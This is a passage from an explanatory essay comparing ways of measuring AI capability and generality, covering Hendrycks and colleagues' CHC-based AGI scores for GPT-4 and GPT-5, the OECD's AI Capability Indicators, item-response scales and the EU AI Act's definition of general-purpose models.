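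He also worked out a way to test metacognition by having a model bet on its answers. He avoided asking the model how confident it is, since its reply might have no connection with what it does next. Suppose a right answer wins $1, a wrong answer loses $3 and abstaining costs nothing. A model that maximises its expected winnings should answer only when it thinks its chance of being right is above 75%, so its choice shows whether its confidence is above that level.

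Turn Bench is an ingenious test, but it falls well short of the human baseline that Burnell and colleagues propose. zxsimon had five human testers, who all found the battle games quite trivial. Their results can show that the games are easy for people, but can't provide percentiles. Anyone can also play the games online, whereas the protocol calls for private tests. zxsimon also wondered whether the models were performing as well as they could, since a score depends partly on how the tester words the prompt.

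The competition covered only five of the ten faculties, so even perfect winning tests couldn't have produced a full profile. The three profiles that Burnell and colleagues published are of hypothetical systems. No one appears to have published a profile of a real system on all ten faculties with the human baseline they describe.

### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

Hendrycks and colleagues had already scored two real models on abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers developed the theory by giving many tests to many people and looking for scores that rise and fall together. For example, people who know a lot of words also tend to do well on general-knowledge questions, which suggests that both tests draw on a broader ability. The researchers used a statistical method called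 factor analysis to find a small number of broader abilities that could account for the correlations between many tests.

The abilities form a three-layer hierarchy, with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and a single general factor called g at the top (*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, 2026). The psychologist Kevin McGrew, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, listed 16 broad abilities in a combined version of the theory. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that are physical, sensory or specialised, such as smell and touch, and based their ten domains on the rest.

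Hendrycks and colleagues call this the most empirically validated model of human cognition, though they also refer readers to its critics. The model has shaped most of the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude bodily skills because they want to measure "the mind rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors".

Hendrycks and colleagues include a separate domain for speed, unlike DeepMind's list. Burnell and colleagues treat speed as a property to measure across all faculties, since it also depends on hardware and network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out DeepMind's domains for metacognition and social cognition, though they test social skills within other domains, including whether a system can work out what someone else knows.

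### How GPT-5 got 57%

For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI system counts as AGI if it has at least the range of mental abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at them. Each of the ten domains is worth ten points, divided among narrower abilities. Mathematics, for example, has two points each for arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus. They published these scores for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025:

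| Domain (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | none |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | none |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | finding rules from examples or feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | sound, images and video |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | made-up facts, some tests of fluency |
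| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | spatial reasoning, scanning, some perception |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| Total | 27 | 57 | |

GPT-5's ten scores add up to the reported total of 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). That is 30 points more than GPT-4, with 13 of them from reasoning and mathematics and 10 from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve.

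A system with 5.7 points in every domain would also total 57%. It would be mediocre at everything, whereas GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and none in memory storage. That domain covers everyday tasks such as recalling a grocery list from an earlier conversation or applying a format that the user explained last week. A system that cannot retain information between conversations would be hard to use for most jobs, even if it were good at mathematics.

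*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the average because strong domains can make up for domains near zero. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the result zero, so GPT-5 would get 0% instead of 57%. But if it gained one point for memory storage, its geometric mean would jump to 49%, while its ordinary average would rise only to 58%. Neither number describes such a small improvement well.

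Hendrycks and colleagues accept the objection to a single number, writing that their total "could be misleading". Their example is a system that scores 90% overall but has no long-term memory storage, which they compare to a person with amnesia. They recommend publishing the profile as well as the total. The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. In Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo complains that many developers publish a single accuracy figure for each benchmark without showing which types of question a model got wrong.

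Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the domains equally is also a choice. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Merging them into one domain raises GPT-5's score to 61%, because its poor memory then counts once instead of twice. His list also separates reaction time from processing speed. Splitting the speed domain as well, with the four tests of reaction, inspection and comparison time in one domain and the remaining six in another, brings the score back to 57%. The two changes happen to cancel out for GPT-5, but they wouldn't for a system with a good memory and slow reactions.

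A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability, which is more than a college degree implies. Many well-educated adults might therefore score below 100%, but nobody knows by how much without testing them. GPT-5's score of 57% doesn't mean that it beats 57% of people. Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance.

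The score also depends on who assesses the model. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can assess a model by hand with the best tests available at the time. They expect people to reach different estimates and to judge for themselves whether an assessor has been reasonable.

In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The 57% is the score of GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, and shouldn't be quoted as the score of current AI. Adam Khoja, one of Hendrycks's co-authors, expected the remaining progress toward AGI to come mostly from ordinary research and engineering, as he and Laura Hiscott explained in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). In a later note on that article, he gave a 50% chance that a system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the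 end of 2030. A system that scored 95% would have to earn some points in every domain, but it could still miss half the points in one of them.

### Do abilities go together in machines?

A short test can reveal a lot about a person because someone who is very good at one kind of mental test will probably be above average at others. If the same is true of AI systems, a few good results would be evidence of general ability; otherwise, testers have to check every ability separately.

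In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people's scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models. Statisticians can measure its strength with the first principal component, the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. In people, it usually captures 40–60% of the variation. Krakauer found that it captured 90% in 19 language models that had taken the same five tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and coding. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found 66% in a sample of 591 models.

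Abilities appear to correlate more strongly in machines than in people, but the comparison is misleading because models aren't a random sample of a population. In a test of children aged 4 to 14, shoe size would correlate strongly with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer language models are better than older ones at almost everything. Krakauer points out two further differences. Models learn from much of the same text, and developers try to improve their scores on well-known benchmarks. Both could produce correlations even if the models had nothing like a general ability.

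He also divided the models by release date and compared their results on four of the tests:

| Period | Models | Variation captured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer suggests that the fall to 64% reflects the arrival of models specialised in step-by-step reasoning, which improved more on some tests than on others. His explanation is plausible, but four models are far too few to establish it. With only three models, as in the earliest period, the first component must capture at least 50% of the variance regardless of the scores. He says his results are provisional and could change with more data.

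The scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave are better evidence against the assumption, although they cover only two models. GPT-5 got ten out of ten in mathematics and zero in memory storage, a combination that is rare in people without a brain injury. None of the benchmarks in Krakauer's main analyses tests long-term memory, so even a correlation of 1 between them wouldn't have predicted the zero in memory storage.

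Hendrycks and colleagues test the ten domains separately, so they don't need abilities to be correlated in machines. But they do assume that a division of abilities that works for people also makes sense for machines, and there is little evidence for that. Krakauer reports that Ilić and Gignac concluded that benchmark scores measure a model's achievement rather than its intelligence. They compared the results to the knowledge people acquire through education, and found little sign of the reasoning people use on unfamiliar problems.

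### Human tests, machine answers

A test that measures one ability in people may measure something else in a machine. Psychologists test working memory by asking someone to listen to a list of words and then repeat them in alphabetical order, which is difficult because people can hold only a few words in mind. A language model that gets the list as text can refer back to it while writing the answer, much as a person could with the list on paper. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for working memory with text, but it isn't clear that they have the ability the test was designed to measure.

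Hendrycks and colleagues address some of these worries. They test narrow abilities separately so that a strength in one area is less likely to hide a weakness in another. They advise testers to reword the questions or use similar ones if a developer may have trained the model on the originals. They also treat success on a particular dataset as necessary for passing a task, but usually not sufficient. These precautions help prevent cheating and overly narrow testing, but they don't show that a human test measures the same ability in a machine.

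Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the problem because they care only about what a system can do, such as keep track of information reliably, and not whether it does so the way a brain does. They also expect AI systems to develop abilities that don't fit the list. But their approach still requires evidence that a score on a laboratory task predicts performance elsewhere. zxsimon notes that decades of research connect human test scores with success at work, while little such research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues say that cognitive tests should not replace testing a system on the work it will do.

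The two proposals also disagree about tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people use and because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They admit that the same model could then seem more intelligent in a better harness, as a person might with a calculator. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures its memory. At a minimum, they require that the people in the sample get the same tools.

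Hendrycks and colleagues regard such tools as "capability contortions", in which strengths in some areas hide weaknesses in others. They argue that searching a database cannot replace a memory that learns from experience, and that rereading huge amounts of text becomes impractical for tasks that last days or weeks.

An AI assistant might save facts about its user, such as her birthday, to a file that it reads before every conversation. On DeepMind's approach, it might do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues could still give it a very low score for memory storage, since the model itself has learned nothing. Testers would need to decide whether such a file counts as memory before comparing scores from the two frameworks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) similarly describes Hendrycks's score and the 2023 DeepMind levels as different quantities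 rather than different estimates of the same one.

Aguilera Briones also argues that people should ask who wrote a definition of AGI, who certifies that a system meets it, and who profits from the answer. Google DeepMind develops AI systems and would be measuring them with its own framework, so the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues propose is important. Hendrycks and colleagues let anyone award a score, which makes it harder for one company to control the result but leaves nobody responsible for updating the scores.

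## The OECD's nine five-level scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is accountable to governments and, unlike Google DeepMind, sells no AI models. It has long compared human skills across countries, and it runs PISA, an international survey of what 15-year-olds have learned. *From PISA to AI*, a post on its AI policy website, describes the long-term aim as "a PISA for AI".

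That set of tests doesn't exist yet. In June 2025 the OECD published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators, which are nine separate scales with five levels each. Experts compare AI systems with a written description of every level. The scales cover physical abilities as well as mental ones:

| Scale | What it covers | Example at Level 1 | Example at Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | understanding and producing speech and text | keyword search | describing a video in words |
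| Social interaction | reading social cues and responding to them | detecting that someone is there | learning new social norms |
| Problem solving | reasoning in several steps | scheduling | untangling real problems that involve people and several fields |
| Creativity | making valuable, new and surprising things | changing an ingredient in a recipe | designing a fashion style that dominates the market |
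| Metacognition and critical thinking | judging one's own knowledge and reasoning | saying how long a lactose-free soup will take to make | finding a vaguely described file and emailing it |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | acquiring, storing and retrieving information | keeping accounts | doing scientific research |
| Vision | interpreting objects and scenes | reading barcodes | following changing traffic |
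| Manipulation | handling objects | moving cereal boxes from fixed positions | helping someone dress |
| Robotic intelligence | acting independently in the physical world | vacuuming a floor | helping a disabled person at home |

On each scale in the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, Level 1 covers things AI has long done well, and a Level 5 system would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The levels in between are ordered by how difficult abilities have proved, or seem likely to prove, for machines. A system can therefore outperform every human and still rank low on a scale. Automated planning programs are superhuman at some logistics problems but reach only Level 2 for problem solving, because someone must first state the problem in technical terms. The game-playing program AlphaZero, a Level 5 narrow system in DeepMind's table, is the OECD's example of Level 3 creativity.

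### How experts wrote the scales

The work took five years. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. Like Burnell and colleagues, they chose to grade abilities rather than work tasks, which are far more numerous. They also drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta.

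More than 50 experts contributed to the OECD's scales, but far fewer worked on any one of them, so the total may suggest a broader consensus than there was. The OECD credits fourteen authors for the social interaction scale, two for the problem solving scale, and one each for the manipulation scale and the knowledge, learning and memory scale.

The evidence behind the scales also varied. The vision group took 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked robustly. Half were at Level 2, only three at Level 4 and none at Level 5. The group also used published research, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT 4o's answers to rate 32 component abilities, such as detecting motion. A chatbot's answers are weak evidence, but the sample of applications also suggested that Level 3 was the highest level with robust performance.

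For metacognition, the authors took three existing benchmarks, estimated how much self-monitoring each question required and compared those estimates with language models' results. Social interaction had far fewer tests, so the authors analysed well-known systems instead. The rating for knowledge, learning and memory was based on what kinds of information AI systems could store, retrieve and learn, given their design. For manipulation, the author found 11 benchmark tasks, but no benchmarks that fully covered Level 4 or 5. Where evidence was lacking, the experts used their judgement.

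### Level 3 in language and manipulation

A Level 3 language system reliably understands and conveys meaning, using knowledge from several large collections of text. It can do some problem solving, logic and social reasoning. It handles most forms of input and output, such as text and speech, and works in a variety of languages, including some with only a modest amount of training data. Its developers can improve it by fine-tuning, or further training on selected examples. Typical tasks are scoring essays and sorting texts into categories. A Level 2 system writes grammatically but draws on a single collection of text and works only in the languages with the most training data.

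A Level 3 robot can pick out and handle the right object in moderate clutter, even if the object is shiny or slippery. It can rotate objects and put them down in moderately awkward positions, though it may struggle to shift its grip quickly. It can work within moderate time limits but may become inefficient when a deadline is tight. A typical Level 3 task is setting a table, compared with putting toy blocks in a box at Level 2 and unloading a dishwasher at Level 4.

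Neither description specifies what share of people could do the same. Many children can set a table, so a Level 3 robot may be no better with its hands than a child, whereas Level 3 on DeepMind's scale means performing in the top tenth of skilled adults. In 2024, AI was also much closer to the OECD's Level 3 in language than in manipulation. Chatbots had just about reached it, but the OECD still placed the best manipulation systems at Level 2.

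### The ratings of November 2024

The OECD's experts settled the published ratings in November 2024. They put AI at Level 3 on four scales (language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory) and at Level 2 on the other five. The ratings describe AI as it was at the time of GPT-4o and the preview version of OpenAI's o1.

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put past achievements in the lower levels and unsolved problems in the upper ones, so the AI of the time was bound to be rated near the middle. The ratings are therefore not evidence that AI had come about halfway to human ability.

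To reach a level, AI must show most aspects of that level's description "consistently and reliably". The closest decision was on language, where the experts placed models at the threshold between Levels 2 and 3 because the models reasoned poorly, made up facts and couldn't learn as they went along. The experts still rated the models Level 3 because they had most of the other aspects. The objection about learning was odd, because the full description of Level 3 requires only that developers can improve a system by fine-tuning it, and continuous learning isn't introduced until Level 4.

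The methods chapter has a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can reliably reproduce all aspects of the ability. Language models would probably have been rated Level 2 under that rule. The chapter relaxes it by allowing a particular system to lack some aspects, since the ratings describe the state of the art as a whole.

The nine ratings don't all describe one system, which matters for anyone who wants to use them to judge generality. Creativity got a 3 because of AlphaZero, while language models were typically at Level 2. (The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, a summary on an EU website, lists creativity among AI's weaker areas, which fits language models better than it fits the official rating.) The manipulation rating came from factory robot arms, which can't write text.

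Two systems at the same level can also have little in common. GPT-4o was at Level 2 for social interaction because it remembered past exchanges well but had no body, no sense of identity and little social perception. Sony's robot dog AIBO was also at Level 2. It had a body, some identity and basic perception, but was worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

### Plans for keeping the ratings current

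The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned a monthly survey of experts, modeled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, to track abilities that public tests don't cover. A 2026 workshop would identify levels that needed new tests, and development of those tests would start in 2027. Alongside the beta, the OECD announced an online repository where researchers could submit benchmarks for review.

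No revised ratings seem to have appeared. In June 2026 the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, presented new work on occupations but didn't mention an update, the survey or the workshop. An OECD conference session in April, *AI's Implications for work* (2026), had introduced a database of occupations based on the scales, and a working paper followed in May.

Some of the 2024 ratings probably hold up better than others. Level 3 problem solving includes mathematics problems described in everyday language, and the OECD's experts thought language models were too brittle for it. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics, which makes that judgement look dated. But they also gave it zero for memory storage, which is consistent with the OECD's view that language models lacked the continuous learning needed for Level 4 in knowledge, learning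 and memory. Only the OECD's experts can issue a new rating, and they would have to weigh both results.

### From abilities to occupations

To learn which jobs AI might change, the OECD compares the level an occupation requires on each scale with the level AI has reached. It takes job descriptions from O*NET, a US database of about 900 occupations. Job experts would rate the requirements of a representative sample of these occupations. Statistical and AI methods would then extend the ratings to the rest.

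The worked example in the OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* is a teacher adapting lessons to pupils' different needs. A girl who stops handing in her fractions homework may find fractions hard, or she may not be able to read the worksheet. The teacher has to find out which, explain things differently and keep her from giving up. The OECD tentatively puts this task at Level 5 for language, Level 4 for problem solving and Level 5 for social interaction. AI's 2024 ratings on these scales were 3, 2 and 2, so it fell short by two, two and three levels.

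The Level 5 ratings for teaching are hard to take literally. A Level 5 language system can learn any language on the fly from small amounts of data, and a Level 5 social system has "unlimited, adaptive social memory". No teacher has either ability. The OECD presumably means that teaching needs the subtlety described at Level 5, but a gap calculated from the full Level 5 description overstates what an AI system would need to do the job.

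*The OECD AI exposure measure*, the May 2026 working paper, applies the approach to occupations across all nine scales and calculates an "AI Capability Gap index". A smaller gap means AI is closer to having the abilities a job requires. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that office and administrative jobs have the smallest total gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. Jobs that depend more on judgement and dealing with people have larger gaps. The OECD stresses that the gaps are not forecasts of job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation and what employers and the public want.

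A total gap, like an average, can hide one crippling weakness. A robot waiter that drops the plates might be only a single level short in total, but the restaurant would still need a waiter. Adding up levels also treats the steps of an ordered scale as equal. (Tests on real work tasks, which other researchers have run, avoid both problems by checking the finished work.)

### The case for and against expert judgement

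A large advantage of written descriptions is that they can cover abilities nobody knows how to test. A scale built only from existing benchmarks would mostly cover language, with very little on social interaction or helping someone dress. Descriptions also have no answer key for developers to train on, and they can show test designers which tests are missing.

A weakness of the scales is that two careful people can read the same words differently, as the OECD's own chapters show. The overview puts metacognition at Level 2, while the chapter with the full scales puts GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at "levels 2-3". Language Level 3 includes "advanced" logical and social reasoning in the overview but only "some forms" of it in the full version, so a rater using the overview would have more reason to keep the chatbots of 2024 at Level 2.

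The examples can be confusing too. On the metacognition scale, many readers would rank the Level 1 task above the Level 5 task. At Level 1, a robot works out whether it can make a vichyssoise without lactose and how long that will take. At Level 5, an assistant has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse "or similar" and email it to Jason. The levels are based on how much self-monitoring each task requires, and in the file task the assistant has to decide what counts as similar enough and whether it can send email at all.

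The problem-solving scale has a more serious mismatch between its description of Level 3 and its illustration. The description likens a typical Level 3 problem to a word problem in a standardised exam, but the OECD illustrates the level with a story about a pandemic, in which AI runs experiments across dozens of robotic laboratories and proposes a viable treatment. A government that planned around the story would expect far more from a Level 3 system than a government that planned around the description.

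The OECD says that many researchers may not agree with its ratings. Its summary table gives one level per ability, with no range and no record of how much the experts agreed. An easy improvement would be to have several people rate each system independently and publish the spread. If nine out of ten raters chose Level 3, readers could trust the result much more than if five did.

The scales also use different human baselines. Level 5 manipulation matches a skilled human, Level 5 vision matches human vision in general, and Level 5 creativity matches world-class creators, while Level 4 creativity matches the general population. The OECD lists this inconsistency among the things to fix. Until it fixes this, readers can't assume that a 3 for vision and a 3 for creativity are equally far from human ability.

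The OECD also has no rule for combining the nine ratings into a level of generality. It suggests only that Level 5 on every scale could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. That bar is extremely high because hardly any people are world-class creators, and a system without a body could never meet it. Below that benchmark, the OECD doesn't specify how to classify a system at, for example, Level 4 for language and Level 2 for social interaction. The lowest of the 2024 ratings was a 2, but no single system had reached Level 2 on all nine scales, so even "Level 2 generality" would have been too generous.

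*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes a different kind of scale, on which each level of an ability corresponds to the proportion of people who succeed at questions of that difficulty. A 3 would then mean the same thing for one ability as for another. Such scales would also require questions that both people and machines can answer, and the OECD's experts found few of these for abilities such as social interaction.

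## Placing people and models on one scale of task difficulty

Another way to define a capability level is to sort tasks by difficulty and find the difficulty at which a system succeeds about half the time. A high jumper who nearly always clears 1.60 metres, clears 1.75 metres about half the time and almost never clears 1.90 metres has a level of about 1.75 metres. Her overall success rate is less informative because it would rise if the organisers set the bar lower. If people and AI systems attempt the same tasks, they can be placed on the same scale, and nobody has to interpret written descriptions of the levels as the OECD's experts did.

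### The item-response formula

Item-response theory, which psychologists use to analyse exams, turns this idea into a formula. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. It gives each test-taker an ability, θ, and each question a difficulty, β:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

The number e is about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 1/2. A model with an ability of 2 would do as follows:

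| Difficulty of question | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% |

These chances lie on an S-shaped "logistic" curve, which flattens out near 100% for very easy questions and near 0% for very hard ones. (METR fits a similar curve for its time horizons, with the time a task takes people as the measure of difficulty.)

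The formula also lets us compare systems that took different tests. Suppose model A gets 73% on an old exam and model B gets 50% on a new one. Model C took both, and got 88% on the old exam and 50% on the new one. C's ability is therefore two units above the old exam's difficulty and equal to the new exam's, so the new exam is two units harder. If the old exam has a difficulty of 1, the new one has a difficulty of 3. A then has an ability of 2 and B an ability of 3, so B is the better model despite its lower score.

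This formula's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so an ability of 3 means nothing until someone ties the scale to familiar tasks or people.

### "Significant generality" in the EU AI Act

The European Union has a practical need for such a scale. Since 2 August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". Article 3(63) defines such a model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The article doesn't specify how many tasks the model must perform, how different they must be or what counts as competent. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that a model qualifies if it has at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it)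 and its developer trained it on a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels).

Regulators need a yes or no for each model, although generality comes in degrees. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, asked outside experts for help. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, proposed a procedure with four steps:

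1. Decide exactly what to test, including any tools or other software around the model.
2. Exclude models that can't take instructions for different tasks, such as a chess engine.
3. Measure the model's ability in four mental domains.
4. Combine the results into one measure of generality.

The four domains are attention and search; understanding and expressing ideas; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. Burden and colleagues chose them from a list of 14 abilities that draws partly on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. They left out several abilities, including memory, planning, metacognition and social interaction, because they think a model can be general-purpose without mastering everything. They accept that others could reasonably choose differently.

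A model that works with several kinds of input and output has to show competence in only one of them. If it reasons well in text but badly in speech, it still meets the requirement for reasoning. The Act's standard is also much lower than DeepMind's Level 3, since it requires competence and does not mention experts.

### Rating the demands of each question

For the third step, Burden and colleagues recommend a method from *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026), which was later published in *Nature*. All four people who wrote the EU proposal also worked on the method, so their recommendation isn't an independent endorsement.

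Zhou and colleagues start with the questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating how much of one thing a question requires, from 0 (none) to 5 or more (very high). Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, a question with ten easy sums is harder to get entirely right than a question with one, but it doesn't require better mathematics.

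GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing almost 290,000 ratings. For example, a puzzle that links five groups in a chain of statements and asks how the first relates to the last may rate 4 for logical reasoning but 0 for understanding other people's minds. To check the ratings, five co-authors rated a sample of 900 themselves and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus was 0.86 on an index where anything over 0.7 generally counts as good. People who hadn't helped write the rubrics might have agreed with GPT-4o less.

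To measure one ability, Zhou and colleagues group questions by their rating for that ability and discard any question that demands more of another ability. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's success rate at each level and define its ability as the level where the curve reaches 50%. For knowledge of natural science, 3,785 questions remained, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3. It answered 62% of those questions correctly. Repeating the hardest ones 500 times each would bring its average below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

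Here the rubrics determine a question's difficulty, and a model's level depends only on its own answers. In ordinary item-response models, difficulty depends on how the tested systems performed, so adding new systems can change everyone's position on the scale.

A model's profile across the 18 abilities can explain results that seem contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, got 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands about level 2 in quantitative reasoning, while OlymMATH Hard demands around level 4 and sometimes 5. The model's ability is 4.5, so it should do well on GSM8K. Asking what level of reasoning such a model can handle is more useful than asking whether it "can reason".

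### Predicting success on new tasks

A level is more useful if it helps people predict what a system will do on tasks nobody has tried. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each of 15 language models to predict, from a question's ratings, whether the language model would answer correctly. They scored the predictions by how often a question the language model got right had a higher predicted chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect predictions would score 1.

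| Questions to predict | Score |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of training | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 |

A fine-tuned language model that read the full text of each question did about as well on familiar tasks, but it scored 0.79 on new tasks and lost more accuracy on new benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that carries over across tests. On a new benchmark, though, the predictions put about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, which would be a high error rate for a hospital deciding which cases to give an AI system.

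These results support the ratings more than the ability levels, because the predictions used all 18 ratings and a measure of how easy a question is to guess, but not the levels. The questions were also easier to grade than much real work. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, and removed about 12% of the remaining questions because two AI graders didn't clearly agree on GPT-4o's answers. In *Scales++* (2025), other researchers put the ratings to a more modest use, selecting smaller sets of test questions that are cheaper to run.

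### How many people could answer a level 3 question?

The 18 scales are meant to be comparable, so that a 3 for logic and a 3 for social science are equally demanding. For this purpose, Zhou and colleagues tied each level to the share of people who can answer a question at that level correctly. As a rule of thumb, this is about one person in 10^(level − 1), or one in 100 at level 3 and one in 1,000 at level 4. They derived this rule by comparing levels of knowledge with statistics on how many people complete each stage of education.

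They also give a more formal definition, based on how many people must be sampled at random for a 95% chance that at least one answers correctly. At level 3 the sample is 1,000 people, which means about one person in 330 can answer. Burden and colleagues use a third figure, one in 1,000. Depending on which figure is used, the share of people able to answer that is implied by a claim that a model has reached level 3 could therefore differ tenfold.

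The rule of thumb also fits one of the paper's examples badly. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this test may be level 4 for understanding other minds. By the rule of thumb, only one person in 1,000 could answer correctly, but most children can by about age five.

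Zhou and colleagues leave a proper calibration to future work. They intend level 4 to mean twice the demand of level 2, but raters only choose between ordered descriptions, and nobody has shown that the steps between those descriptions are equal.

Burden and colleagues suggest calibrating the levels by giving people a few hundred questions for each domain. A few dozen answers per question would be enough at the lower levels. Confirming that only one person in 100,000 can answer a question would take around 100,000 people, so for the hardest questions Burden and colleagues would extrapolate from easier ones or recruit specialists. Testers would still have to choose a reference group.

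### Where to draw the line

Once a model has a score for each domain, regulators could require a minimum average score, or set a pass mark and count how many domains the model passes. Burden and colleagues tried the ordinary average, the geometric mean and the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores the most of the three.

They used abilities that Zhou and colleagues had measured for 15 language models, without the proposed human calibration. The number of models that count as general-purpose depends heavily on the threshold:

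| Minimum average | Models that qualify, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| 3.0 | 8 |
| 3.5 | 8 |
| 4.0 | 4 (OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini, and two DeepSeek-distilled models) |
| 4.5 | 1 (o1) |

The choice of average hardly matters for these models. GPT-4o scores 3.90, 3.87 or 3.84, depending on which average is used. Burden and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. Based on the scores they report, each model would fall on the same side of every threshold whichever average they used. They conclude that the ordinary average is a reasonable choice because it is the simplest.

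Different averaging rules give similar results here because language models have fairly even abilities across the four chosen domains. The choice of rule would matter a great deal if a regulator added long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

Burden and colleagues think a threshold of 4.0 fits people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and they say it would include GPT-4o. But GPT-4o's averages are all below 4.0. Llama 3.1 405B would also miss the threshold, at 3.73, while a DeepSeek-distilled model with 14 billion parameters would pass, at 4.13. It would be strange for the law to treat the small reasoning model as general-purpose but not GPT-4o, which millions of people used for all kinds of tasks.

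Burden and colleagues suggest that a model might have to pass in three of the four domains to count as general-purpose. But their experiment counted six scores, because they split language into understanding and expression, and reasoning into logical and quantitative. Those two domains therefore counted twice, and the experiment didn't directly test the three-out-of-four rule. It showed that models near the threshold can gain or lose general-purpose status when the required number of passes changes by one.

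Burden and colleagues deliberately leave it to the authorities to set an official threshold, and recommend reviewing it periodically as models improve. The top of the scale will also need work. The o1 model already averaged 5.33, above the highest level the rubrics describe, and very few of the questions were hard enough to test it properly.

### What the Commission uses in practice

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a general-purpose model mainly by the computing power used to train it. A model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. An earlier working paper suggested a threshold of 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick.

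The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is "not an absolute rule". A model above it may exceptionally fall outside the definition if it lacks significant generality, and a model below it may qualify if it is general and competent enough. The Commission therefore needs a way to judge generality in unusual cases, but its published criterion doesn't include a test of abilities. Burden and colleagues' report states that it doesn't represent the Commission's position, and the guidance doesn't indicate that the Commission has adopted their method.

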